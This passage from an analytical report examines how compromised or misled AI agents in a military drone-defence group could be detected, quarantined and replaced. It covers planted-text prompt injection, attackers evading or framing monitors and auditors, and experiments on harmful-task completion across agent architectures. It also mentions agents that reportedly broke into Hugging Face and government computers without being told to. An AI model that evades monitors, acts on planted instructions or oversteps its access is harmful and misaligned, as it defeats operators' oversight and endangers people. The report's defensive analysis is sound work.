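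The guidance isn't binding, and armed forces often have to accept risks a company could avoid. If an enemy plans its attacks with agents, planning by hand may be more dangerous. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend expanding an agent's access in stages and withdrawing it after failures, which an armed force could do without limiting agents to office work. At the base, the coordinating agent could spend its first months suggesting patrol changes to a person, and start ordering them only after the operators had tested it with planted reports.

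## Detecting, isolating and replacing components

Tighter permissions limit what a compromised S2 can do, but S2 stays in the group and keeps reporting until someone notices and removes it. The operators then have to continue with fewer members, or without the coordinating agent if that is the one they lost.

### Signs of compromise

Attestation checks whether a component's software has been altered. The base sends drone S2 a random number. A protected chip on the drone computes a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs the hash and the random number together. The base compares the hash with the one it recorded at installation, and the random number shows that the answer is new. Many systems compute the hash only when the computer starts, so they can miss malware that later runs in memory and leaves the stored program unchanged.

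Monitoring software can also look for unusual message patterns. S2 normally sends one report a second to the fusion service, so a request from S2 to the launch rail should raise an alarm whatever it contains. But this check misses a false position that S2 sends at the usual time and in the usual format.

Catching the false position requires comparing S2's reports with those of other members, as the residual tests for the shared picture do. When members exchange text, another language model can make the comparison. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested an "Inspector" agent that read and corrected every message, along with instructions for the other agents to challenge one another's work. Their three-agent programming team scored 76.2 out of 100 on a coding test. The score fell to 43.3 when the researchers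 rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made hidden mistakes. Using both defences raised it to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss.

A language model that checks messages can also be misled by them. In one example from Huang and colleagues, agents accepted code that still contained a bug because of a comment that the bug was already fixed.

The attacker may also control some of the checkers. *MAS-Shield* (2025) assumes an attacker who can coordinate compromised workers with compromised auditors, and it picks the first auditors at random so that the attacker can't predict who will check what. The design requires that fewer than a third of the auditors be compromised. A small group like the base can therefore tolerate few compromised auditors, and in a pool of three, even one would violate this requirement.

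### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the group exchanges 10,000 messages in a night and ten of them are malicious. A detector catches 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Genuine messages | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 alarms are real, or about 4%. In general, if p is the share of messages that are malicious, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

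share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + a(1 − p)).

Here p is 0.001, so there are about a thousand genuine messages for every one that is not, and even a small false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 4.8%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one genuine message in 1,100. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need more than 17 hours to check a single night's alarms.

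A detection rate therefore means little without a false-alarm rate. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reports that a prototype of Panoptic Junction, the Army's AI system for monitoring its networks, detected malicious activity with 87% success. In October 2026 the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, put the figure at roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA. Neither article gives a false-alarm rate, so 4% of the system's alarms could be real, or close to 100%.

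Counting alarms for each drone doesn't solve the problem either. If each drone sends 2,500 messages, a healthy drone produces about 50 false alarms in the night. If all ten malicious messages come from S2, it produces about 59. The count varies randomly by about seven, so S2 hardly stands out. Ten malicious messages within one minute would be obvious, because a healthy drone sending one message a second averages only about one false alarm a minute, but a patient attacker would spread them out.

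Requiring two detectors to agree helps more. If their errors were independent, the group would get about eight real alarms and four false ones that night, so two-thirds would be real. But it would also miss 19% of malicious messages instead of 10%. Detectors that examine the same data are also unlikely to err independently.

An alarm also deserves more weight when other evidence points to an intrusion. If one message in ten were malicious, 83% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

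### Quarantine and false accusations

Quarantine cuts a suspect component off from the group while someone examines it. If the operators quarantine S2, the fusion service ignores its reports, the permission service refuses its requests, and the drone flies home for inspection.

NGC2 automatically quarantined an application during testing in 2026. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division told Axios that the application stayed isolated while investigators worked out whether an attacker had compromised it. The article doesn't give their conclusion or the number of healthy applications quarantined, so it doesn't show how accurate the mechanism is.

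NGC2 has dozens of applications and can perhaps do without one for a few hours, but the base has only four drones. Suppose its software quarantined a drone at the first alarm from the detector described above, which wrongly flags 2% of healthy messages. A healthy drone sending one message a second would have a 0.98⁷⁵ ≈ 22% chance of staying in the group for the 75 seconds that an attack lasts. The defenders would probably lose most of their sensors to false alarms alone.

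An attacker can make this worse by making healthy members look faulty. If the group quarantines both drones when their reports conflict, a compromised S2 can remove S1 from service by contradicting it. If the group trusts the majority, S2 and a compromised S4 can both report an aircraft in S1's sector, and S1 looks faulty because it reports an empty sky. An attacker with no access to the network could fly a decoy where only S1 can see it, so that S1's report conflicts with the others'.

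Quarantining an honest drone by mistake also leaves the group less able to tolerate compromised ones. Under the 3f + 1 bound, the four drones can tolerate one compromised drone. If the operators quarantine an honest S1 and leave the compromised S2 in place, the remaining three can't tolerate any.

Designers can make quarantine less drastic. The fusion service could keep recording a suspect drone's reports without using them, so that the operators can restore the drone quickly if it is healthy. Before quarantining a drone, the software could also wait until another drone covers its sector, and require a different kind of evidence, such as a failed attestation. A limit of one automatic quarantine at a time would stop an attacker from removing the whole patrol. But an attacker who has framed S1 then has some protection for S2, because the software cannot automatically quarantine S2 until a person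 intervenes.

### Defence agents aboard the vehicle

A jammed drone can't send its logs to headquarters for analysis, and a NATO research group has designed software for this situation. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that defends the computers on a single vehicle, ship or drone, mostly without outside help. At the time, the group knew of no software that could do all of this.

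Kott and colleagues assume that enemy malware will get in. They think central defence is often infeasible because the enemy may jam the links or a vehicle may have to keep radio silence, and they don't expect the crew to have the skill or time to defend it themselves. Their defensive agent has five main functions: it works out the state of its surroundings, plans and chooses actions, carries them out, cooperates with other agents, and learns. It also monitors the effects of each action and adjusts.

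The agent may delete or quarantine software, but only under rules of engagement and only on the computer where it runs. At the base, the second restriction would stop a compromised defence agent on S2 from quarantining S1. Kott and colleagues accept that even an uncompromised agent may break the computer it defends, and they weigh that risk against the death or destruction that inaction could cause. Commanders should be able to observe and redirect the agent, though communication links will often be too poor for this.

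The agent also has to hide, because enemy malware will try to find and destroy it. But software that hides and deletes other programs looks a lot like malware, so another friendly monitoring tool might raise an alarm about it.

### Project Griffin

The Army is now buying a system that responds automatically to attacks on its networks, though not on individual drones. Under Project Griffin, agents would read data from the Army's network sensors and take defensive action, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the requirements for the system, called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node.

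The Army wants administrators to be able to set and audit confidence thresholds, which determine how strongly the agents may respond. A "master kill switch" must stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an undo function must reverse commands the agents have triggered. The system must also distinguish real threats from false alarms and keep a complete record of its actions.

Thresholds are a sensible way to handle the false-alarm problem, provided the confidence figure accounts for how rare attacks are. If the detector in the example reported 90% confidence because it catches 90% of malicious messages, every alarm would pass an 80% threshold, including the 200 false ones. The undo function can restore a blocked connection, but it can't recover a warning missed while the connection was blocked.

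Griffin's agents could become targets. Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's defensive cyber work, warned companies that vulnerable agents would add ways into the network. His concern applies especially to agents that can block connections, because an attacker who steers one can use the authority the Army gave it to quarantine healthy systems.

In October 2026 the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the programme's pilot, worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The companies have not yet shown publicly how often their agents act on false alarms.

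### What people decide, and how quickly

In AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Pugh says he wants Griffin's agents to respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously". He adds that this raises policy and legal questions. The Army hasn't yet settled which actions the agents may take alone.

Army Cyber Command is more restrictive about the agents it already uses. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in August 2026 that people remained responsible for all decisions about risk (DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). He also called the balance delicate because agents move much faster than people. In October he said that a human was still in the loop for every agent's work, and that the command would gradually give the agents more autonomy as they proved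 themselves (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)).

DVIDS's *Speed as a Weapon*, an Army account, describes soldiers who already spend less time searching data for threats and more time assessing threats that software has found and choosing how to intercept them. This saves time, but the soldiers then depend on the software to find the threats that matter.

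The commander at the base has much less time to decide than the 75 seconds between detection and impact. Suppose S3 needs 30 seconds to get a close image, and the interceptor must launch at least 20 seconds before the attacker arrives. The commander then has 25 seconds to decide. If an alarm about S2 appears during that time, nobody can investigate S2 before the launch decision.

The commander can still check whether the decision depends on S2, because the fusion service can recalculate the track without S2's reports almost immediately. In the original example, the aircraft would be at 3,000 metres with an error of 30 metres, instead of 3,012 metres with an error of 27. S3's image would still show an attack drone, so the case for launching would be almost as strong. If the track disappeared without S2, the commander would know that the case depended entirely on a suspect component.

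People should decide before a raid, when they have more time, which members of the group the software may quarantine, how many it may quarantine at once, and which ones only a person may remove.

### Replacing the coordinating agent

The base can keep a second copy of the coordinating agent on standby. The active copy sends a short "heartbeat" message every second, and the standby takes over after missing five in a row. But the standby can't distinguish between a failed active copy and a link jammed by the enemy. If the active copy is still working, the drones then have two coordinators, and S3 may receive conflicting orders.

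Engineers use a vote to prevent two coordinators from commanding the drones at once. Three computers vote, and a coordinator needs two votes, so if jamming splits the computers, at most one side can elect a coordinator. Each election also produces a higher number than the last. The new coordinator puts this number on its orders, and drones that have seen it refuse orders with a lower one. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) notes that standard voting procedures such as Paxos and Raft need 2f + 1 computers to survive f crashes, fewer than the 3f + 1 needed when f computers may send false messages.

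A compromised coordinator keeps running and sending heartbeats, so the other members need a way to vote it out. That vote also lets a compromised S2 accuse a healthy coordinator, and the replacement may also be compromised. According to *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), in one leader-based design for language-model agents, several compromised leaders in a row force resource-intensive re-elections. If two such leaders each waste ten seconds at the base, the group loses 20 of its 75 seconds.

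A successor that runs on the same model and reads the same outside feed may be misled by the same planted post. The base would be safer if the first successor were ordinary software with one limited job, such as keeping every sector covered. This software would make poorer use of unusual information, but it could keep the drones working while operators examined the coordinating agent.

### Restoring clean memory

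Replacing the coordinating agent achieves little if the new copy loads the old one's memory. Operators need backups of that memory that an attacker can't alter, and some idea of when the attack began. Suppose a false note entered memory on the first night and operators discover it on the twentieth. Restoring the backup from before the first night removes the note, but also everything useful the agent has learned since.

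Good provenance records let the operators keep the later notes that didn't depend on the false one, instead of having to guess or discard everything. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) observes that restoring an earlier state is much harder in a group than for a single agent, because shared memory and the links between agents spread the damage. The document agent, for example, may have copied the claim about birds into its own notes and may send it back to the restored coordinating agent the next day.

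The operators should therefore block the post that the false note came from, then simultaneously restore all the members that shared the note.

### Withdrawing credentials from a member out of reach

If the enemy captures S2, the base can withdraw S2's credential without contacting S2, but it must notify every member that might accept a message from S2. S3 may be behind a hill or under jamming, and it will keep trusting S2 until the notice arrives. A short-lived credential limits how long S3 can go on trusting S2, but it may still be valid during the raid.

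The base can sign a withdrawal notice that any member may pass on, so S4 could deliver the notice when it next flies near S3. S2 probably wouldn't forward the notice, but it couldn't forge a different one. When S3 reconnects, it should receive the list of withdrawn credentials before it shares any data, and then mark the reports it accepted from S2 while disconnected.

An attacker who gained the power to withdraw credentials could remove every uncompromised drone from the group. To guard against this, the base could require signatures from two people or two separately protected computers, though this would slow the response to a real capture.

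*SoK* (2026) treats the membership list as a part of a group's security that must change as agents join, leave or take on new roles. It also notes that the share of malicious members can change when membership changes during a task. Chu makes a related point about attacks that spread between agents. A group that starts a task within its 3f + 1 limit may therefore exceed it before the task ends.

### Acting on old information or waiting

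A member that loses contact has to choose between acting on what it last knew and waiting. Better software can't remove this choice, as Gilbert and Lynch proved in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002). They considered three properties:

1. Consistency: every reader gets the result of the latest completed update.
2. Availability: every request to a working computer eventually gets an answer.
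3. Partition tolerance: the system keeps its other guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages between two groups of computers.

No system can guarantee all three. Suppose the commander approves an attack on an aircraft, then learns that it is friendly and cancels. The base records the cancellation, but the enemy has jammed the interceptor's link. The interceptor's software checks its local copy of the record to see whether the approval is still valid. If the copy responds immediately, it returns the old approval, because no message about the cancellation has arrived. If it waits for confirmation, it may wait forever. The software cannot distinguish this situation from one in which the commander never cancelled.

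The better choice depends on what the member can do. A sensor drone can usually continue its last patrol and store its reports, since the worst likely result is a gap in coverage, but an interceptor can destroy a friendly aircraft. The two interceptors at the base need different rules if one has already launched and the other hasn't. The figures are again illustrative.

| Interceptor | What it knows when the link fails | Degraded mode | Cost |
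|---|---|---|---|
| First, in flight | The commander approved one track, which has stopped updating | Continue for five seconds and attack only if its own camera finds an object that matches the track; otherwise fly to a safe area | The attacker may escape, or a last-second cancellation may not arrive |
| Second, on the rail | It has no approval | Stay locked, but accept the commander's signed approval over a direct cable if the ground radar confirms the target | The base can't launch it if the cable or radar also fails |

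The search is limited to five seconds because a track goes out of date quickly. In that time, an aircraft flying at 40 metres per second can move 200 metres from its last known position, and a longer search would make the interceptor more likely to find something else.

The cable on the rail lets the commander keep control when the coordinating agent or the radio links fail. The commander would have fewer images and no recommendation, but could still stop an attack. Axios reports that some soldiers in the NGC2 trial temporarily lost parts of the platform because of connection problems, and whiteboard maps offered an even simpler fallback.

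These rules give an enemy a reason to jam, because jamming can disarm an interceptor by cutting it off. But launching automatically on loss of contact would be worse, because an enemy could then jam the base and leave the interceptors to attack decoys or returning friendly drones.

A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that agents that lose contact should keep acting on the commander's intent, as human subordinates do, while the commander takes responsibility for the risk. The author's evidence comes partly from agents he runs at home to buy underpriced computer hardware, where an error costs money. The argument is stronger for a patrol drone than for an interceptor. The commentary also reports that a June 2026 memorandum ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so the official limits may change.

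### Whether the group should have a coordinator

The effort of protecting, replacing and restoring a coordinator invites the question of whether the group should have one. The argument for removing it has three premises:

1. A single coordinator is a single point of failure.
2. Removing it removes that failure.
3. No equal weakness takes its place.

If all three premises hold, a group without a coordinator is safer. The first is mostly right. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists potential single points of failure among the drawbacks of central orchestration. A standby copy helps if the coordinator crashes, but much less if an attacker can deceive both copies in the same way.

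The second premise holds only if the designers remove every dependency that the group's members have in common. If four drones choose their own tasks but still use one fusion service, an attacker can misdirect them all through the track list. If all four run the same language model, an attacker can misdirect them all through a flaw in that model.

The third premise is the weakest. Without a coordinator, the drones must accept messages about tasks from one another. Connecting n drones to one coordinator takes n links, while connecting every drone to every other takes n(n − 1)/2. For ten drones, that means 45 links instead of ten. An attacker can also try to use any drone to influence the others.

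Decentralising a drone group makes it safer if the group can outvote one compromised drone, but more vulnerable if one is enough to mislead it. Suppose every component independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. A single coordinator then has a 5% chance of being compromised. With four drones and no coordinator, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%, while the chance that two or more are is about 1.4%. The coordinator may also be easier to protect than a drone over enemy territory. If its risk were 1%, a group that relied on it would be slightly safer than even a decentralised group that can outvote one drone.

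Outvoting a bad member takes time. The language-model groups that Berdoz and colleagues tested often failed to reach a valid agreement, even when no member lied and they had up to 50 rounds. If each round took two seconds, the base's 75 seconds would allow only 37 rounds. Ordinary software would agree much faster, but only on simple decisions such as choosing a number.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms. A hierarchy concentrates authority but makes it possible to enforce rules in one place. Members of a flat group can check each other's work, but this depends on knowing who the members are, and the group can settle on a false consensus.

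### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for hierarchies. They put one faulty agent into each of six language-model systems and tested the systems on coding, mathematics, translation and judging text. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones, where each agent passes its work to the next. The order was the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, because the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems under the two ways of introducing errors and doesn't explain how these fit with 5.5%.

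In the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was always a subordinate, so the main results show what happens when S2 is compromised and the coordinating agent is not. In a smaller coding test, Huang and colleagues corrupted agents that gave instructions to others. One system scored 25.3 when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3 when its assistant was. Another scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. Neither was one of the hierarchical systems, but the results support the first premise, that corrupting the agent that gives the orders does more harm.

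Redundancy may also explain the hierarchical systems' advantage better than hierarchy does. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a top-level agent that sees several answers to the same problem. One of the two flat systems had only two agents, so neither could outvote the other. At the base, a coordinating agent would gain little from its position if S3 were the only drone that could see the target.

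Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, also favour central checking. Across 260 combinations of models, tasks and structures, they estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. These errors were ordinary mistakes rather than the effects of an attack. The independent agents also didn't communicate with one another, so the comparison doesn't show how a group of drones that cross-check their reports would do.

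Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to groups of GPT-4o agents arranged as a star, where one orchestrator directs the others, a chain, where each agent passes work to the next, or a mesh, where all agents communicate directly. The table shows the share of harmful tasks each structure completed.

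| Type of task | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing (100 tasks) | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Writing code (160) | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Using a desktop computer (44) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The star was the riskiest structure for browsing and the safest group for the other two kinds of task, though it beat the mesh on desktop tasks by only two tasks out of 44. The only large difference between star and mesh was in browsing, where the mesh was safer. Hagag and colleagues suggest that every agent in the mesh could see the whole request and refuse it, while the star's orchestrator broke it into harmless-looking steps. However, the mesh completed only 81.0% of legitimate browsing tasks, against 97.6% for the star. When its agents also shared their memory, the mesh matched the star's 97.6% and completed 8.0% of harmful tasks.

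*ORBIT* (2026) also found the star riskier than the mesh when a weaker model, Qwen, did the same browsing tasks, but here the mesh was riskier than a single agent. Without added defences, harmful requests succeeded in 17% of attempts against a single agent, 22% against a mesh and 36% against a star. The paper doesn't claim that this order holds elsewhere. Better-trained models resisted most of these requests. GPT-5.4, for example, completed at most 3% of the harmful browsing tasks in any structure that Hagag and colleagues tested.

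In these browsing tests the attacker is the user, whereas at the base the user is the commander and the danger comes from a planted post or a captured drone. Seeing the whole task helps an agent refuse an openly harmful request, but S3's order to fly north would still have looked reasonable. The 2026 results contradict the idea that hierarchy is always safer, but they don't show that a base without a coordinator would withstand a compromised member better.

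Before each flight, operators can also load every drone with a fixed patrol route, signed by the base, to follow if the coordinating agent fails. The drones wouldn't need to elect a leader or agree on a plan under jamming, so S2 would have no vote to corrupt. The routes couldn't adapt to the raid, so they would work only for a short time, while the commander controlled the interceptors through the cable.

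## Whether an enemy would choose these attacks

An enemy who could misdirect a coordinating agent might still prefer to jam its links or bomb the building it runs in. Armed forces already know how to do both. So the claim that the integration layer is an attractive wartime target needs more than the existence of flaws. It rests on four premises:

1. An enemy can reach the integration layer.
2. Corrupting it achieves more than jamming or destroying it.
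3. The effect is predictable enough for a commander to plan on.
4. The access lasts until the enemy needs it.

A commander who makes the attack part of a planned offensive needs all four, but some attackers need fewer. A spy who only wants to read the patrol routes doesn't need a predictable effect, and someone who finds a flaw an hour before a raid doesn't need lasting access.

### Two attacks during the war in Ukraine

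On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, all in one consumer section of the network. *Defending KA-SAT*, by Saunders and Colaluca, describes malware on customers' terminals and several further attacks that seemed intended to keep users offline. Viasat was still fending off attempted attacks at the end of March, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in the legal database of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

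The timing suggests that the attackers had prepared their access and kept it until the invasion, which supports the premises about reach and lasting access. But they used the access to cut communications, not to falsify them. Even this simple outage hit far more customers outside Ukraine than inside it.

The second case involved spying. In August 2023, cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries published the *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report* (CISA, 2023) on malware that targeted Android devices used by Ukraine's armed forces. The agencies found that Infamous Chisel kept a hidden connection to each infected device and periodically collected data from it, including data from applications specific to the Ukrainian military. They attributed the malware to Sandworm, a Russian state hacking group.

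Ukraine's security service believed that Russian intelligence had prepared the campaign by studying Ukrainian tablets recovered from the battlefield. SC Media's *Ukrainian soldiers' phones targeted by Chisel malware* reports that the service said it had blocked attempts to reach the armed forces' system for exchanging combat data. The Five Eyes agencies say the malware stole information from devices. Both accounts can be true if the attackers got into some tablets but not into the central system. The agencies rated the malware's sophistication as low to medium and found little effort to hide it, so an enemy doesn't need an exceptional tool to get into a soldier's tablet.

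Neither attack involved AI agents, and no publicly known case involves an enemy corrupting a fielded group of them. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't work, because there have been few groups to attack. The strategy that created Agent Network dates from January 2026, and in February Jacobs reported that Scout AI's system was at least a year from being ready to deploy. Armed forces also have good reasons to keep a successful attack secret. In the best-known incidents of 2026, agents were the intruders. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* mentions agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face and into Australian government computers without being told to attack.

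### Reaching the integration layer

The Ukrainian cases fit the view that an enemy would usually get in by conventional means. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that an attacker who already has network access will often find it more practical to attack the software and data around an AI model than to calculate inputs that fool the model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. If this view is right, an enemy's chances depend mainly on captured tablets, unpatched software and overly broad permissions like those criticised in the NGC2 memo.

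Planted text is the main exception, since the attacker only has to write something that a member of the group will read. Keeping the network separate from the internet doesn't prevent this if staff or software regularly bring in outside reports, and an intelligence system would be of little use without them.

It is therefore plausible that a capable state could gain the access these attacks assume, though more so for a tablet or a public feed than for a well-guarded headquarters server.

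### What corruption adds to jamming

Chinese military doctrine provides the best-known argument for attacking whatever joins an opponent's forces together. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a RAND Corporation study, describes how China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has come to see war as a clash between "operational systems". In a passage that appears in The National Interest's *China's New War Strategy Is More About Confusing Enemy Forces*, Engstrom explains that on this view an enemy loses once its system can no longer function, even if much of its army survives.

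Drawing on Engstrom, Wuthnow's *PLA Systems Attack* lists five parts of such a system: command, firepower, reconnaissance and intelligence, information confrontation, and support. An integration layer joins several of these. OODA Loop's *What You Should Know About China's Destruction Warfare Doctrine* quotes a more direct description, from a US Joint Staff report, of a plan to target the "linkages and nodes" that hold a networked force together.

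This supports the choice of target more than the choice of method. *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), from the US Army's training command, TRADOC, predicts that the PLA would attack command posts with jamming, cyberattacks, and missiles or other weapons guided by the posts' electronic emissions. All of these could disable a coordinating agent without deceiving it. These sources are American accounts of Chinese thinking about command posts and networks, and Engstrom wrote before anyone was building groups of language-model agents. They don't settle whether the PLA would try to corrupt an opponent's AI when it could jam the links instead.

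Corruption has two advantages over jamming. The defenders may not notice it, whereas jamming gives them a reason to switch to their degraded modes. Jamming can also disrupt the attacker's own radios, and Wuthnow notes that the Chinese theory assumes one's own system keeps working.

The advantages have to be large enough to make up for a lower chance of success. Suppose that jamming reliably costs the base-defence group 20 of its 75 seconds. A planted post that sends S3 away costs the base 45 seconds, but works only three times in ten. On average it then costs the base

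0.3 × 45 = 13.5 seconds,

so jamming is the better choice. The post does more damage on average only if it works more than 20/45 ≈ 44% of the time.

An attacker who has broken into the network could also stay hidden and keep reading. Each false order risks exposing the access, and months of patrol plans may be worth more than one diverted drone. The operators of Infamous Chisel collected information, and the KA-SAT attackers cut service. The premise that corruption gains more than other methods therefore has the least support in the public record, although successful deception is also the attack least likely to become public.

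### RAND's sceptical case

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), also at RAND, asked whether an enemy could realistically hide a valuable object from the US military's AI. They examined software that interprets camera images, radar images and intercepted speech, and concluded that adversarial attacks on it pose less risk than academic research implies. They did not study decoys, false data delivered through a network, or language models that coordinate other systems.

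For the camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from as high as 400 feet. The Jeep carried printed patterns designed to confuse object-recognition software. When the researchers added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed versions stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them clearly. An enemy might need a pattern at least the size of a football field to hide something from a distant aircraft.

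Video also gives the defender many chances. Even if a pattern fooled the software in 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second the software would still recognise the vehicle about once every

1 / (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds,

often enough to track it. This assumes that mistakes in successive frames are unrelated. Successive frames look much alike, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the real gaps could be longer.

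In a radar simulation, metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered the recognition model's score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised its score to 56%.

The speech test compared a sophisticated attack with cruder ways of disguising a voice. The table shows how often software correctly identified the speaker in recordings of Mandarin Chinese.

| Change to the recording | Speaker identified |
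|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Sophisticated attack (inaudible noise calculated to mislead speech software) | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate, which seems the crudest change, worked best, and a 10% reduction did substantial damage without an audible difference. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the sophisticated attack, which was designed to mislead software that transcribes speech. It fooled that software every time when delivered digitally, but failed when the researchers sent it over a radio.

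Language-model coordination changes part of this result. RAND's attackers usually struggled to deliver the attack through the physical world, not to fool the model. In a simple test with digital images, an attacker who knew nothing about the model cut its accuracy from 73% to 18%, and one who knew everything about it cut it to 8%. A planted post avoids most of the delivery problem, since its words don't blur with distance and the attacker doesn't have to break into anything to publish them. The coordinating agent may also act after reading one summary, without the 30 looks a second that a model watching video gets.

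However, the document agent might leave the crucial line out of its summary, much as the camera lost the pattern at a distance. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective conventional options. That argument also applies to attacks on language models. An enemy who wants S3 to fly north could post a misleading report, but could also fly a cheap decoy there.

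### Planning on an uncertain effect

A commander can't tell from laboratory success rates what will happen in a particular operation. DARPA's *SABER*, a programme page from the Pentagon's research agency, says that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on AI models in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. An enemy planner faces the same uncertainty and has less access to the target.

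How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can wait. An offensive with a fixed start time can't depend on a post that works three times in ten. But a small raiding party can watch the base, see whether S3 flies north, and attack only if it does. If each night's attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten nights is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

Failed attempts may alert the defenders. Suppose they notice one failure in ten and then block the attacker's account for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds before this happens is still

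0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 81%.

Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since a post that fails against a model once may well fail against it again. The example still changes the earlier comparison with jamming, because an attacker who can see the result and choose the moment loses little if the post fails and gains the full 45 seconds if it works. Unpredictability is therefore a stronger objection to using these attacks in a large coordinated offensive than in harassment and small raids.

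### Keeping the access until it is needed

An enemy may have to prepare an attack long before a war that might never start. Meanwhile, the defenders install updates, replace keys and change models, usually without knowing that the enemy is there. If these changes had a one-in-five chance each month of closing a particular entry point, the chance that it was still open after a year would be 0.8¹² ≈ 7%. The enemy would therefore need several entry points or would have to keep finding new ones.

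Once defenders discover an attack, they may be able to repair the model quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, and distributing it as a software update takes only hours. They expect an attack on image recognition to work only once if it is discovered, because defenders can retrain the model on that example. Retraining is less reliable against planted text, since an attacker can reword it. Attackers who adapted to published defences against prompt injection usually defeated them. Defenders can easily block the account that posted the text, but the attacker can easily open a new one.

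This premise is therefore stronger for an account on a public feed than for malware in a network that the defenders keep changing. The account needs no hidden access to the network, although a change of model can still make the text it posts useless.

### What ECHOTRIBBLE adds

In October 2026 The Intercept reported on US Army documents describing ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme to develop AI agents that would attack an adversary's computer systems. Army Cyber Command runs it with an Army technology centre and a defence non-profit in Georgia. Help Net Security reports that a document for contractors lists offensive missions as the programme's main purpose, and that nobody outside the programme knows whether it has produced a working tool. Tom's Hardware reports in *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* that the Army assessed 65 proposals from 6 to 8 October and shortlisted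 five.

The programme is evidence that at least one major military wants agents that can attack networks, including networks with no internet connection. It is weaker evidence that an enemy would choose the attacks in this report, because neither article identifies groups of AI agents as a target, and the contractor document defines neutralising a target as disabling or deleting it, not deceiving it. It is reasonable to guess that an adversary would be interested in these attacks, but ECHOTRIBBLE doesn't demonstrate that.

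The experts who criticised the plan mainly doubted that the Army could predict what its agents would do. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether an agent might knock out an American water utility while passing through it to reach a target. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at RAND, said that current public AI lacks the worldly knowledge that lets a young Marine recognise a bad idea. The KA-SAT outage shows that side effects like the one Anderson described are possible without AI, and an attacker who worried about them would have another reason to prefer a missile.

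The project page for ECHOTRIBBLE says the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Army Cyber Command currently keeps a human in the loop for all its agents' work, which MeriTalk reports includes attacking networks as well as defending them. To meet the ECHOTRIBBLE requirement, the Army would have to change that practice.

### How far the civilian experiments carry over

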